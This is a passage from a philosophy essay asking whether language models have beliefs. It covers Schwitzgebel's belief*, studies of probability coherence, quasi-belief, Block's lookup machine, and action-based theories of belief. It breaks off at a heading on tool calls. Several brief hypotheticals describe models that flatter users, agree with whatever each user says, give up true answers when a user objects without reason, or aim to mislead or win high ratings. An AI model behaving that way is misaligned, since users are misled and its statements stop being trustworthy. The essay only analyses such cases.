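The definition no longer uses the word "believes*" and mentions only prompts, outputs and unnamed states that lead from one to the other. To believe* P is to be in whatever state has the role the definition gives to s₁. An inference is then a transition between states that affect outputs in the ways the definition describes. Schwitzgebel applies the same technique to belief proper, but his finished definition also mentions conscious experiences.

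### Cobalt and manganese

The claim about cobalt is Schwitzgebel's test case, and the table applies each condition to it. In the periodic table, manganese (atomic number 25) is followed by iron (26), cobalt (27) and nickel (28).

| Condition | A model that believes* the claim | A model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts it when asked | Answers "cobalt" however the user words the question | Answers "cobalt" to one wording and "iron" to another |
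| Uses it where relevant | Mentions cobalt's position when explaining why its atomic number is two higher than manganese's | Gives a reason that puts cobalt somewhere else |
| Rarely denies it or professes ignorance | Rejects the suggestion that cobalt comes just before iron | Agrees with the suggestion, or replies that it doesn't know the order |
| Draws what follows | Works out from manganese's number that cobalt's is 27 | Gives the right position and then the wrong number |
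| Stays stable until evidence arrives | Keeps to its answer when a user merely says "I don't think so" | Switches to nickel as soon as the user objects |

The last row is hard to apply because another person's disagreement is sometimes evidence. A student who changes her answer when a chemistry teacher corrects her is being reasonable. A model that changes its answer when a user claims to be a chemistry teacher may be reasonable too, although it has less reason to trust the claim. Giving in to a user who offers no reason and claims no expertise is clearer evidence against belief*.

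In March 2025 Schwitzgebel put the question to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes answered correctly and sometimes didn't. In one reply it first named iron, then calculated that the element must have atomic number 27 and said that this was iron. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He also asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes preferred waffles, sometimes preferred eggs and sometimes declined to choose. He concluded that neither model had the belief* in question.

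The waffle result shows little about models' general abilities, because a person with no settled view about breakfast would waver in the same way. The reply about cobalt is more interesting because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the right numbers available and still contradicted itself within a few lines, like someone who knows the order of the elements but miscounts while thinking aloud. If the model reliably gave the atomic numbers, it could have believed* that cobalt is element 27 while having no settled belief* about which element is two places to the right of manganese. Many people who studied chemistry are in the same position until they count.

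Schwitzgebel concluded that language models did not generally meet the conditions, because they made things up, reversed themselves and reasoned inconsistently. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, though he cited Ganapini, Sokol and Chawla's *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* (2026) for a contrary view. He also warned against setting the standard too high, since people are inconsistent too. He found it difficult to tell where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins.

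### How consistent recent models are

Both models Schwitzgebel tested are now out of date. Researchers have since studied consistency more systematically, mostly by checking whether the probabilities a model gives to related claims fit together.

To do this they need some way to measure how strongly a model holds a claim. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues propose one in *Are language models rational?*. They consider the question "Is it the case that P?" and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to every answer that amounts to yes. They call this sum as(P), and they call the matching sum for answers that amount to no ds(P). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is

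cr(P) = as(P) / (as(P) + ds(P))

Suppose a model asked whether P gives a probability of 0.60 to answers that amount to yes, 0.15 to answers that amount to no, and 0.25 to refusals and changes of subject. Its credence in P is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. The formula excludes evasive answers so that a model that often declines to answer isn't counted as doubting P. Hofweber and colleagues also exclude answers such as "I am quite sure that P", so that they can check separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. They acknowledge that the measure won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

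Credences ought to obey the laws of probability, so a model's credences in P and not-P should add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports how far Qwen3.8-27B, a model with publicly available weights, departs from this rule. The departure was 0.293 when probabilities were taken from the first token of the model's answer, a method close to Hofweber's, and 0.122 when the model stated them in words. A departure of 0.293 is large, equivalent to giving 0.80 to a claim and 0.493 to its negation. Jev, a system whose native output is probabilities, did better at 0.064, but the probabilities it gave to three mutually exclusive options exceeded the correct total by 0.14.

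The two figures for Qwen come from the same weights, so a model's consistency depends partly on which of its verbal dispositions we measure. People can likewise answer yes-or-no questions carelessly but give more sensible answers when asked for odds. The conditions for belief* include no rule for which kind of answer should count for more.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which connects the probability of an outcome with the probabilities of the circumstances that might lead to it:

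P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not-B) P(not-B)

Suppose a text message suggests that its sender is probably still at the office. A model assigns a probability of 0.7 to her being there, 0.9 to her being late for dinner if she is, and 0.2 to her being late if she isn't. Together, these imply a probability of 0.69 that she will be late. If the model answers 0.9 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

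The most and least coherent of the seven models differed by a factor of about 4.5, though this doesn't show how coherent the best model was. Some incoherence persisted. It was tied to particular questions, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and tended to accompany wrong answers. The link to particular questions is more useful than the spread between models because it suggests a way to approach Schwitzgebel's difficulty. If a model's answers to some questions repeatedly fail to fit together, those questions are good places to doubt that it has a belief*. The link with wrong answers supports this, though a model can also be coherently wrong.

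*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherent answers to related questions as weaker evidence when they come from a single conversation. A model that has already given a probability of 0.7 has that number in its context when it answers the next question, and can adjust its answer to match. In separate conversations it has no earlier answers to match, so coherence there is better evidence of a standing disposition.

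Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, examined something close to Schwitzgebel's fifth condition. They wanted to know whether a model that accepts a claim on its own still accepts it alongside the other things it considers possible. They studied 12 models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, which are the numbers that developers adjust in training. For each model they trained a probe, a small program that takes the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and estimates whether the model treats the sentence as true, false or neither. They then gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and defined the stability of P as

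γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) stays above the belief threshold) / (number of claims x)

Here x ranges over every other claim in the test that the model does not treat as false. If there are 200 such claims and P stays above the threshold for 176 of them, its stability is 0.88. Typical stability was 0.88 for claims about which country a city is in, 0.74 for word definitions, and 0.71 for claims about what a medicine treats.

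The probability that the probe gave a claim in isolation accounted for less than half of the variation in stability, so claims with similar probabilities could differ a good deal in how stable they were. Claims that were unusually fragile in one model also tended to be so in the others, although Dies and colleagues caution that this may be partly because they used the same claims and the same kind of probe throughout.

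These figures describe internal states, so they bear on belief* only if those states affect what a model says. Dies and colleagues tested this by repeatedly challenging the models in conversation. Among claims that the probe had rated equally probable, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3 percent of the combinations of model and subject. So the measure predicts something about verbal behavior. But the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the figures may not carry over to the strongest ones.

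There is less recent evidence about whether models draw the conclusions their statements support. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study by Berglund and colleagues, which found that models could be competent with "A is B" and still fail with "B is A". This is a serious lapse under the fourth condition, because the second statement follows trivially from the first. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite work which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately. Together with the newer results on probability, this evidence supports ascribing many individual beliefs* to models, especially about well-known facts, but not treating everything a model asserts as something it believes*.

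### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers introduced a similar notion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes P if its behavior can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses the definition only for "quasi-belief", so that people can discuss what a model takes to be true without first settling whether it really believes anything.

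Suppose a programmer asks a model for a script, and the model uses commands that work only on Linux. She can explain this by saying that the model quasi-believes her computer runs Linux and quasi-desires to give her a script that works. She can also use this explanation to predict what the model will do if she mentions that she uses Windows. The explanation is just as useful whether or not she thinks machines have minds.

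This view depends on what counts as an "appropriate scheme." Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs* that we can make sense of any behavior if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. If a model writes Linux commands for a Windows user, for example, we could say that it believes the user is lying, or that it wants the script to fail. To rule out such explanations, we need some standard for what a reasonable agent with the same information would believe. Wilder also argues that being predictable is not enough, since we can predict what a clock will do without attributing beliefs to it.

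Chalmers argues that a core of consistency is enough to interpret language models in this way, though critics might say the models are too erratic. On his view, we can attribute quasi-beliefs to a model only where it is consistent. Schwitzgebel takes much the same approach when he credits models with beliefs* about Paris but not about waffles.

Belief* and quasi-belief will usually apply in the same cases, but Schwitzgebel and Chalmers define them differently. Schwitzgebel gives conditions for believing* a single claim, and they don't mention what the model wants. Chalmers pairs quasi-beliefs with quasi-desires, because an interpreter has to attribute both at once to explain what a system does. If a model trained to flatter its users agrees with whatever each of them says, an interpreter might conclude that it quasi-desires to please them and quasi-believes something different from what it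 tells them. Under Schwitzgebel's conditions, the same model would not believe* the claims on which it keeps changing its answer.

Both notions leave open whether the system really believes anything. A system can have belief* with or without consciousness, so on Schwitzgebel's own view a believer* might be a full believer or only an in-between one. Someone who holds that belief consists only of verbal and inferential dispositions will say that belief* is belief, while a representationalist will want to know what internal state produces the dispositions. Quasi-belief is belief if interpretationism is true, and it may fall short if some other theory is. Every ordinary human believer has quasi-beliefs too, so "quasi" doesn't mean "fake".

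So someone who argues that a model has beliefs because it has beliefs* or quasi-beliefs must also show that belief requires nothing more.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking things up. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and outputs the next line. It will say that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, give the right atomic numbers and back down when given good evidence, because the stored conversations include ones in which a sensible person does these things. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own. Saying that it has beliefs about cobalt seems just as odd as calling it intelligent.

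Nobody could build the machine, because even if a conversation offered only ten sensible choices at each of a hundred words, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if belief consists in saying and inferring, then anything with the right dispositions has beliefs, including a machine we can only imagine. Schwitzgebel grants that, on behaviorism and interpretationism, even an object made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react as a believer does.

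The machine meets Schwitzgebel's fourth condition, even though it may seem unable to infer anything. The condition requires only that the machine output Q or enter a state that makes it more ready to output Q, and its place in its stored conversations is such a state. For example, after it says that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, the sensible continuations from that point give cobalt's atomic number as 27.

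We could rule out the machine as a believer by requiring that a single state help produce its answers to many different questions. The machine stores separate entries for each conversation, so no single state helps produce all its remarks about cobalt. This is probably why it seems to believe nothing, but this explanation depends on how the machine works inside, which superficialists consider irrelevant to belief.

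A superficialist can instead accept that the machine has beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) gives this view some support. It distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on it much less. If belief is shallow, we may be reluctant to say the machine has beliefs because we picture an ordinary filing system, which could never do what Block's machine does.

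Language models don't seem to work like Block's machine in any case. Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence against the charge that models merely memorize text comes from small models trained on narrow tasks. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then used probes to read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When they altered this internal record, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and a network trained only on games that began with three of them did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

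Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and observed it change from memorizing to calculating. At first the network answered every training problem correctly but did badly on new ones. After much more training, it developed a general method, did well on new problems and lost the parts that had stored individual answers.

These results show that training on sequences can produce something better than a list of answers, but not that large models always generalize in this way. Goldstein and Levinstein mention later work suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with many special-purpose rules. But the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues that replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude models also point to internal states that affect both inferences and reports. A defender of the verbal view who wants to exclude Block's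 machine can therefore require shared internal states without excluding language models, but she would have to give up the claim that verbal dispositions are enough however they arise.

### Whether a model can change its mind

Grace Helton has argued that you have a belief only if you are able to revise it. Goldstein and Levinstein set out her argument as two premises: you have a belief only if you ought to revise it in response to strong evidence against it, and you ought to do something only if you can.

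This seems to create a problem for language models. During training, developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. They usually freeze the weights before release, so conversations with users don't change them. If the model's beliefs are stored in its weights, it can't revise those beliefs during a conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from the text in their prompts, which is called in-context learning. For example, if you give GPT-3 the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then ask for Marie Curie's, it is more likely to give the kind of answer you want. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that had to work out what a series of examples had in common. With more examples, GPT-2 improved roughly as the ideal reasoner would.

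These examples don't quite support the reply, because learning that a user wants nationalities is different from giving up a claim about the world. A better example would be a model that names the head of a company, reads a news report that she has resigned, and from then on names her successor and draws the right conclusions about who will sign the accounts. A model can do this without any change to its weights.

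The revision disappears when the conversation ends, so the next user may hear about the old chief executive again. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with human forgetting. A closer comparison is someone with severe amnesia who learns of a friend's death, grieves, and the next morning asks how the friend is. We would still say that she believed the friend was alive before she heard the news and that she changed her mind when she heard it, even though the change didn't last.

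Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active while a model processes a prompt, from dispositional beliefs, which would be stored in its weights. They concede that Helton's argument may leave models with only occurrent beliefs, because the stored information doesn't respond to evidence.

A dispositionalist doesn't have to concede this much, because a tendency to abandon a claim when shown good evidence against it can be part of the pattern that makes up a belief. Fixed weights can produce that tendency, just as a spreadsheet's fixed formulas produce different totals when the entries change. Schwitzgebel's fifth condition requires stability only until contrary evidence appears, so a model with fixed weights can satisfy it. The model has no way to retain the change, but that matters more to the question of what has the belief than to whether there is one.

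Helton requires that a believer be able to respond to good evidence. This condition becomes demanding if a model changes its answers for the wrong reasons. A model that drops a true claim because a user repeats an objection is not responding to evidence, so its readiness to revise doesn't show that it meets the condition. The results on conversational challenge are therefore as relevant to Helton's requirement as the results on in-context learning.

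### Whether predicting text aims at truth

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different worry in *Are language models rational?*. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Many representations aren't beliefs. For example, if you aren't head chef at a French restaurant, you make a mistake by believing that you are, but not by imagining it. Philosophers describe this difference by saying that belief aims at truth.

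A bare model's training instead rewards internal states for helping to predict how a text continues, and the text may be a novel, a lie or a flat-earth pamphlet. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world accurately can help with this. Learning some physics, for example, would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. Hofweber and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that even if an accurate picture of the world usually helps, its purpose is still to predict text. If a simpler but false picture predicted the text better, training would favor it, and nothing would be wrong with it by the standards of that training.

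Human beliefs may not pass this test. Natural selection favored brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and accurate beliefs were useful largely because they helped with this. If a false belief had helped more, selection would have favored it. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that human perception still acquired the function of showing us how things are. But then they would need to explain why a model's picture of the world couldn't acquire a similar function by helping it predict text.

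They conclude that bare language models generally lack beliefs but that assistants may well have them. Developers who turn a bare model into an assistant often reward it for truthful answers, and this can give its internal states a new purpose. Adding a camera could have a similar effect, by making those states respond to what is in front of the camera, and so could training the model on text that someone had selected for being true. Text that was true by luck wouldn't be enough, because their account depends on what the states are for. They admit that the link to truth may be indirect, since human raters reward what they believe to be true.

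The same reasoning applies to inconsistency. Hofweber and colleagues ask why a model should be consistent when the text it learned from is full of contradictions. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster can't be, because no standard of rationality applies to it. They think a bare model is more like the toaster, but that a model trained to be truthful can be criticized for contradicting itself, because two contradictory claims can't both be true.

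A dispositionalist can reach similar verdicts for different reasons. Schwitzgebel holds that the history of a system's dispositions doesn't affect what it believes, except where the dispositions themselves depend on that history. But he can still distinguish believing from imagining by what each leads people to do. An accountant who imagines being a head chef doesn't stop when reminded of her real job, and she doesn't turn up for the evening shift, whereas someone who believes she is a head chef is disposed to reconsider. The third and fifth conditions for belief* require something similar of a model. A bare model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet will keep describing the Earth as a disc, even if the pamphlet has just quoted good evidence that it is a globe. A chat assistant will usually say that the Earth is round and explain what is wrong with the pamphlet.

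The two approaches would disagree about a model that acquired an assistant's dispositions by accident. Suppose developers trained a bare model on text that happened to be true and consistent, and it learned to answer questions, draw conclusions and correct itself exactly as a truthful assistant does. Hofweber and colleagues would have to deny that it has beliefs, since nobody designed or rewarded its internal states for being truthful. Someone who thinks that saying and inferring are enough would have to say that it does, because it would say and infer everything the assistant does.

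## The view that belief requires action beyond language

A woman who believes there is beer in the fridge can say so, draw conclusions from it, and go and get one. A system that only produces text can't get the beer, and two lines of thought suggest that this counts heavily against its having beliefs. Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus define belief by how people act to get what they want. Murray Shanahan, an artificial intelligence researcher, emphasizes that people can go and find out whether what they say is true.

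### Why belief and desire come as a pair

Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry* defines belief and desire together. A person wants something if she is disposed to act in ways that would help bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is disposed to act in ways that would help satisfy her desires if that belief and her others were true. Marcus, in *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1990), gives a similar definition. A person believes that S if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if S were the case, whether or not it is.

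Both definitions mention desire because no act follows from a belief alone. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge but dislikes beer will leave it there. The same act can also come from different beliefs, since a man who opens the fridge may be after beer or milk. An observer therefore has to work out what he believes and what he wants together, and can only do so by looking at many of his acts. If he goes to the fridge when he wants a beer, offers one to a guest and leaves beer off the shopping list, he probably believes there is beer in the fridge, because few other combinations of belief and desire would explain all three acts.

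A system that only answers questions gives an observer much less to go on. Suppose a user asks where the beer is and the system outputs "in the fridge". Several combinations would make sense of this answer:

| What the system might want | What it would have to believe |
|---|---|
| To tell the user the truth | There is beer in the fridge |
| To mislead the user | There is no beer in the fridge |
| To get a high rating | Users will give "in the fridge" a high rating |
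| To continue the text as a human writer would | A human writer would put "in the fridge" here |

The first row is the only one in which the answer expresses a belief that there is beer in the fridge. More questions would help tell the rows apart, because a system that wanted to mislead would give false answers on other subjects too, and one that wanted high ratings might praise a bad poem. But a system that wanted high ratings would also give true answers to most factual questions, because users usually prefer them. Those answers would look just like the answers of a system that wanted to tell the truth.

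It is also possible that the system wants nothing. In that case it has no beliefs on Stalnaker's definition, because there are no desires for its acts to satisfy. To answer this objection, a defender of the verbal view has to show that the system gives its answers in order to achieve something, not just that the answers are true and consistent.

Neither definition requires a body, however. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take "act" to include verbal behavior. They also think that, on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, even a simple reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns from rewards by trial and error) could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goal. A program that finds its way through a maze but can't produce a sentence may therefore be a clearer case of a believer than a fluent chatbot, because its goal is much easier to identify.

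Even if speech is a kind of action, other actions can outweigh it as evidence of belief. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies Marcus's theory to psychiatric patients. It describes a patient's utterances as "verbal actions" and recasts the question of whether delusions are beliefs as whether she genuinely believes what she says. Suppose a woman insists that her neighbors have poisoned her dinner, and then eats it with a good appetite. Her statements are some evidence that she believes it is poisoned, but her eating is strong evidence that she doesn't. A system that only answers questions never does anything comparable to eating the dinner, so its assertions are never tested this way.

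### Shanahan's hierarchy

Shanahan's argument depends less on desire than on contact with the world. In an earlier paper, he wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because it only predicts sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he did not mean that a system built on text prediction could never have beliefs, as some readers had thought. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work in asking how people use words, and avoids claims about what belief really is. When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing.

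In Shanahan's example, a person who is asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can walk over, look inside and answer, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan regards situations like this, in which people find something out and adjust what they say and do, as the original setting for the word "belief". He doesn't mind a colleague saying that ChatGPT thinks she wrote some paper, because this is a convenient way to make sense of the conversation. But in its full sense, "belief" suggests abilities that the chatbot lacks.

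Shanahan thinks "belief" needs fewer caveats as developers add more to the bare model. The table lists his steps, and its last column extends the pot example to each one.

| System | What this step adds | What the system could do about the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Probabilities for the next token | Nothing |
| Conversational system | One loop that builds up a reply and another that takes turns with the user | Ask the user to look |
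| System that also takes images | Input that isn't text | Examine a photograph the user has taken |
| System with tools | Actions such as retrieving web pages and running code | Read a water sensor that is connected to the internet |
| Robot, or a character in a simulated world | A camera and control over movement | Go and look, and check again later |

Shanahan thinks the idea of belief is bound up with behavior, and a bare model is completely passive. A conversational system at least does something. Images give it something outside language that its words can match or fail to match, though in the earlier paper he warned that such a system might report a dog because the picture contains a kennel. A person who was unsure could step closer. With tools, a system can look for evidence and correct itself, which is part of what the person does when she checks the pot. A robot can also choose where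 to look, act on what it finds and discover that it was wrong.

In the earlier paper, he recommended as much caution with robots as with other systems, because the robots of the time could do very little and their language models had learned from text alone, rather than by talking to people during shared activities. In the later note, he said the need for caution lessens at each step. The two positions are compatible if it matters how much a system does with its body, as well as whether it has one.

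The first use of a word doesn't determine how far people should extend it. "Memory" first applied to people and animals, but people now say without caveat that a computer has run out of memory. Shanahan could answer that this example supports him, since a computer's "memory" no longer implies that anyone remembers anything. If "belief" changed in the same way, saying that a model has beliefs would tell us much less than it seems to.

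His reason for caring about the pot is more persuasive than the history of the word. In the earlier paper, he argued that nothing counts as a belief about our shared world unless the believer can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. But other people's reports are evidence too. If a user tells a chatbot that the pot is empty and it stops saying that the pot is full, it has responded to evidence much as someone on the telephone would. The chatbot has no way to check the report for itself, however.

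### A person whose whole life is text

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that producing text doesn't allow for complex enough action. They reply that some models now control robots, and that text allows plenty of action anyway. They point out that much of what people do today already takes place in text. They also imagine a person who acts only through text, and they see no barrier to this person having beliefs and desires.

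This seems right. A woman who never left her bed could run a business, quarrel with a supplier and fall in love, all by sending messages. Some people with locked-in syndrome, who can move little except their eyes, communicate by picking out letters one at a time, and nobody concludes from this that they have stopped believing things.

But the woman in bed is a human being with much more than text to draw on. She can see her room and feel hungry, and she probably remembers walking around. A closer comparison would be someone who has only ever sent and received text. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss such a case elsewhere in their paper and are much less sure about it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people using it. One islander then invents a catapult and describes it. The skeptic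 claims that the octopus can't represent the catapult because it has no contact with anything on the islands.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong judgment about the octopus. They accept that it carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what the islanders will say about it, but they find it unclear whether the octopus could reason well about how the catapult would behave in new situations. They also say that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what produced the text, just as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. So the person confined to text shows that a believer's actions can be limited to language, but not that its inputs can be. Shanahan's pot raises both issues.

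The woman in bed writes to the supplier because she wants a refund, so her messages give an observer what Stalnaker's definition requires. Goldstein and Levinstein look for something similar in a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, who had language models play economic games. In one, the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played as responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it tended to ask for less as responder if it had already played as proposer.

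Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. A game helps narrow down the possible combinations of belief and desire, because each move has a payoff and an observer can check whether the moves tend to increase it. But these results have a simpler explanation. A conversation that already contains offers and replies may make some numbers more likely to come next, whether or not the model has learned anything about what the other player will accept. Both models are also several generations old.

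Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in the wording of a question changes what a model does, it is hard to see its outputs as different ways of pursuing one goal. They suggest that the model might still have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users to achieve it. This would give the model a desire of the kind that Stalnaker's definition requires, but it would also make the model's assertions poor evidence of what it believes.

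They also worry that language agents get their goals from the user's instructions, so that any desire we attribute to the agent just repeats those instructions. Getting a goal from someone else can't be enough to rule out desire, since a translator gets her assignments from clients. But she also wants to be paid and to do good work, and these desires explain which assignments she accepts and when she argues with a client. Answering the worry would require finding goals in a model that play a similar role across different users' requests.

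### Paralysis and the Weather Watchers

Unlike the person confined to text, people with total paralysis don't act, yet we don't doubt that they have beliefs. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, explains why this is compatible with defining mental states by dispositions to act. He counts anyone who is disposed to try to do something as disposed to do it. A paralyzed woman is still an agent, and she would try to get up if her house caught fire. He observes that paralysis is frustrating partly because it leaves people with dispositions that don't lead to actions.

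Strawson's Weather Watchers are a harder case. They are intelligent beings, rooted to the ground, who take a great interest in the weather. They expect rain and hope for sunshine, but they have no means of acting and, as Strawson describes them, not even a disposition to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, reads the story as mainly an attack on the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, and thinks it succeeds. If the story is coherent, it also counts against defining belief as a disposition to act, since the Watchers believe that it will rain without being disposed to do anything about it.

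Stalnaker's defenders could say that the Watchers have the right dispositions, because if they had legs, those who expected rain and wanted to stay dry would look for shelter. Milligan reports Strawson's answer that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions can't include turning that thing into an agent. Without this restriction, almost anything would have almost any disposition. For example, Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone first arranged them into him, but the pile isn't disposed to applaud.

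Milligan also gives more ordinary examples of desires that no action could satisfy. Someone may wish that a past event had gone differently, or hope for a friend's sake that the friend's theory about a distant planet is correct. Milligan thinks it also stretches the idea of a triggering condition too far to insist that such a person would act if he thought it would help.

A believer may therefore fail to act for at least three different reasons. Consider the belief that a patient's pills are in the second drawer:

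- A nurse who is on vacation has the disposition to open the drawer when the patient needs the pills, but the occasion doesn't arise.
- A paralyzed nurse has the disposition and the occasion arises, but her body prevents her from acting.
- A Weather Watcher who somehow learned where the pills were would have no disposition to open the drawer, because nothing short of rebuilding it would enable it to act at all.

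A pure chat assistant isn't much like the paralyzed nurse, because it has no blocked disposition for an excuse to apply to. The nurse would try to open the drawer and fail, whereas the assistant produces nothing that would count as an attempt to move a hand. If a user asks it to open the drawer, it will probably explain that it can't.

Whether the assistant is more like the vacationing nurse or the Weather Watcher depends on how much would have to change before it could act. Strawson's restriction rules out changes that turn something into an agent, but Milligan points out that it allows changes to something that is already one. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program, so it is hard to credit the model with the dispositions that program would have. An assistant that already holds conversations is more plausibly an agent.

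One way to tell is to look at what happens when developers connect the assistant to equipment. If they have to retrain the network before it can control a robot arm, the training creates the disposition. If the same network sends sensible commands as soon as it is given a description of the arm and a program to execute them, it already had the disposition, and the assistant was more like the nurse on vacation. A single network might be ready to use a shopping website but not to control an arm, so the answer may differ among the actions that a belief could lead to.

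An assistant that turns out to be like the Weather Watchers might still be excused for not acting. Schwitzgebel mentions the Weather Watchers, along with paralysis, as cases in which missing behavior is excused. The Weather Watchers have no disposition to act that something could be blocking, so he must think that the complete lack of a disposition can sometimes be excused. A defender of language models could argue that an assistant is excused in the same way because it has never had a body.

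The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Watchers have feelings about the weather as well as drawing conclusions about it. They look forward to sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains. Strawson claims that wanting is more closely tied to such feelings than to action, although Roughley finds little argument for this. If the feelings are what persuade us that the Watchers have beliefs, then their case doesn't show that a system whose feelings are in doubt has beliefs too. Someone who wants to excuse the assistant from the action requirement has to argue that what it says and infers makes up for everything else it lacks, which is more plausible for some beliefs than for others.

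### Three beliefs compared

On Schwitzgebel's account, each belief has its own stereotype, so missing actions may matter more to some beliefs than to others. His paper on superficialism mentions three examples: that Paris is the capital of France, that the pills are in the second drawer, and that plaid dungarees are hideous. He doesn't compare how much missing actions matter to each, so the weights in the following table are an analysis based on his theory rather than his own view.

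| Belief | Saying and inferring | Acting beyond language | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Most of the stereotype: naming Paris when asked, or concluding that foreign ambassadors to France probably work there | Minor: going to Paris to visit the French parliament | Minor: surprise at reading that the capital is Lyon |
| The pills are in the second drawer | Important: telling a colleague where they are, or concluding that they are safe from a toddler | Most important: opening that drawer when the patient needs them | Minor: surprise if the drawer is empty |
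| Plaid dungarees are hideous | Important: saying so, or thinking less of a friend's taste | Important: refusing to buy or wear them | Most important: distaste at the sight of them |

We can test these weights by imagining people who say the right thing but act differently. Suppose a man always names Paris as the capital of France, but once takes a train to Lyon to see the French parliament. We would assume he had made some odd mistake about the parliament or the train, because he has given the right answer for years and may never have another reason to act on it. Now suppose a nurse tells everyone that the pills are in the second drawer but goes to the third drawer every evening. At first, we might suspect that she was acting out of habit. But if she kept searching the third drawer and never tried the second, we would doubt that she believed what she told people.

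A chat assistant never goes to a drawer, but neither does a nurse on a telephone helpline. Suppose a caller tells her that his pills are in the second drawer, and when he later becomes confused, she reminds him where they are. She believes that the pills are in the drawer, though she will never see it. An assistant could say everything she says. But she would go straight to the second drawer if she were in his house, and this is among the most important dispositions in the stereotype for this belief. An assistant that only chats may lack it, so it would match less of this stereotype than of the one for the belief about Paris, even if it answered questions about both equally well.

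The two beliefs also differ in how people check them. To find out whether someone has moved the pills, you have to look in the drawer or rely on someone who has looked. Most people would check whether Paris is the capital of France by reading, since walking around the city wouldn't tell them much, so a system that can only read is at much less of a disadvantage there. Shanahan's example of the pot therefore raises a serious problem for the belief about the pills but not, at first sight, for the belief about Paris.

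Shanahan could object to taking beliefs one at a time like this. His condition about evidence applies to every belief about the shared world, and understanding what a city is may require some contact with streets and buildings. The octopus example raises the same problem about catapults. If such understanding can't come from text, an assistant doesn't believe that Paris is the capital of France, however well it answers. If text is enough, there is little reason to require bodily action for this belief, since people rarely act on it except by speaking and writing.

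The belief about dungarees is the hardest of the three to attribute to a text-only system. People often call clothes hideous to be funny or to agree with a friend, so we learn more from what they buy and wear. An assistant never has to wear the clothes it chooses, but it can make some similar choices in text. For example, if a user asks it to describe a character with excellent taste, it might avoid dressing her in plaid dungarees. This would be better evidence than a direct answer, but the choice could also come from knowing what most readers consider tasteful.

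Giving a system a body would supply more of the missing dispositions for some beliefs than for others. A robot that went to the second drawer whenever a patient needed pills would have the most important disposition that the text-only assistant lacked. A robot that refused to put on plaid dungarees would match more of the relevant stereotype than a chatbot does, but it might still feel no distaste for them.

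## The view that tools and agentic work supply the missing action

Connecting a language model to other software costs much less than giving it a robot's body, and produces a language agent that can search files, run programs and change documents. Someone who thinks belief requires action beyond language could accept that such an agent has beliefs, as long as running a program counts as action of that kind.

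### How a tool call works

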